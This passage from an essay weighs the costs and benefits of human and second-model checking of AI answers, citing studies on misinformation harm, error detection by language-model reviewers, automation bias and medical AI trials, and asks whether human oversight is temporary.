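Checking the highest-stakes answers finds few errors in this example, but they are the ones that could do the most harm. It is hard to decide which answers those are. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* describes a study of 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation. Only 46 of them (41.1%) met all three of the study's conditions: the item created a substantially false belief, enough people believed it for something specific to follow, and those people could and would act on it. More than half of the items with over a million views had little potential for harm, while a much less popular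 fake video of an MP changing parties came up in Parliament. A firm that checked only its most widely read answers could therefore miss dangerous ones. It would do better to check deadlines, doses, payments and deletions, because people act on them and often can't undo the result.

AI-assisted checking looks best in the table only because the second model is assumed to flag 60% of the errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) inserted errors into scientific manuscripts and asked two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, to review them. The models found 12.1% of the 145 verified errors with an ordinary request and 22.2% when told to verify the content. With the ordinary request, neither model found any case where the text reversed a trend in the data. Both models are old, and current ones are likely to do better. But if the second model in the example flagged only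 22% of the errors, people would catch about 40 of the 200.

Asking the same model several times is not a reliable substitute. It exposes errors that vary between answers, such as the football dates. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) counted errors that a model repeated identically in ten out of ten samples, which a majority vote can't remove. A second model is more useful when it has good sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged, in which giving chatbots selected evidence improved their verdicts. Full Fact also saw answers improve once there was an article to cite.

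A checker who knows that the second model has passed an answer may also read it less carefully, which can lead to errors of omission. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a related trade-off when a system withholds its uncertain predictions. Automation bias did less harm overall, but people missed more of the cases they were looking for. The firm in the example should therefore spend some of the 850 hours it saves checking a random sample of the unflagged answers.

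### Is human checking temporary?

The argument for treating it as temporary starts with the possibility that checkers make things worse. A person who reviews answers sometimes replaces a right one with a wrong one. Let *f* be the share of right answers that she spoils. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a fact-checker corrects 60% of a model's errors but makes 0.5% of its right answers wrong. If the model is wrong 4% of the time, she removes 240 errors per 10,000 answers and adds 48. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, she removes 30 and adds about 50. In the second case, the answers would be better without her checking, unless the errors she removes are much more serious than the ones she adds.

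Medicine may already be close to this point for some written cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial, access to GPT-4 improved physicians' treatment decisions but made them slower, and physicians with the model did not clearly beat the model alone. In a 2026 trial, two ways of working with AI both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* reports that collaboration again had no automatic advantage over AI alone. Because the physicians worked from written cases, these trials provide little evidence about whether a doctor would notice, from seeing the patient, that the case description was wrong.

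People who expect human checking to be permanent often point to responsibility. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis needs someone who can answer for it, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a clinical expert should keep both the authority to decide and the accountability. The EU's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires continuing human oversight of its use. This argument doesn't depend on the error rate, so it would still hold if models became more accurate.

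But a legal duty to have a checker doesn't ensure that the checking works. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* points out that hospitals want AI for bone marrow analysis because experts are scarce and short of time, and that automation bias is most dangerous under those conditions. Experts who do less of the analysis themselves may also lose the skill they need to catch the system's errors. Their signature would then give the patient someone to blame but very little protection.

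The two positions conflict less if checking is divided into three jobs. Reading every routine answer looks temporary, because the benefit shrinks as the model improves but the cost doesn't. Human approval of irreversible actions is worth keeping for much longer, since one rare error there can cost more than years of a checker's salary. Checking random samples remains necessary for as long as anyone wants to know the error rate, and it becomes more expensive as errors become rarer.

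Finding out what is true in the first place is the hardest of these jobs to hand over to a model. A model can find that an asylum seeker's allowance has risen to £9.95 because an official published the new rate. It could correct its answer about the burning ambulances because a reporter had already investigated the picture.
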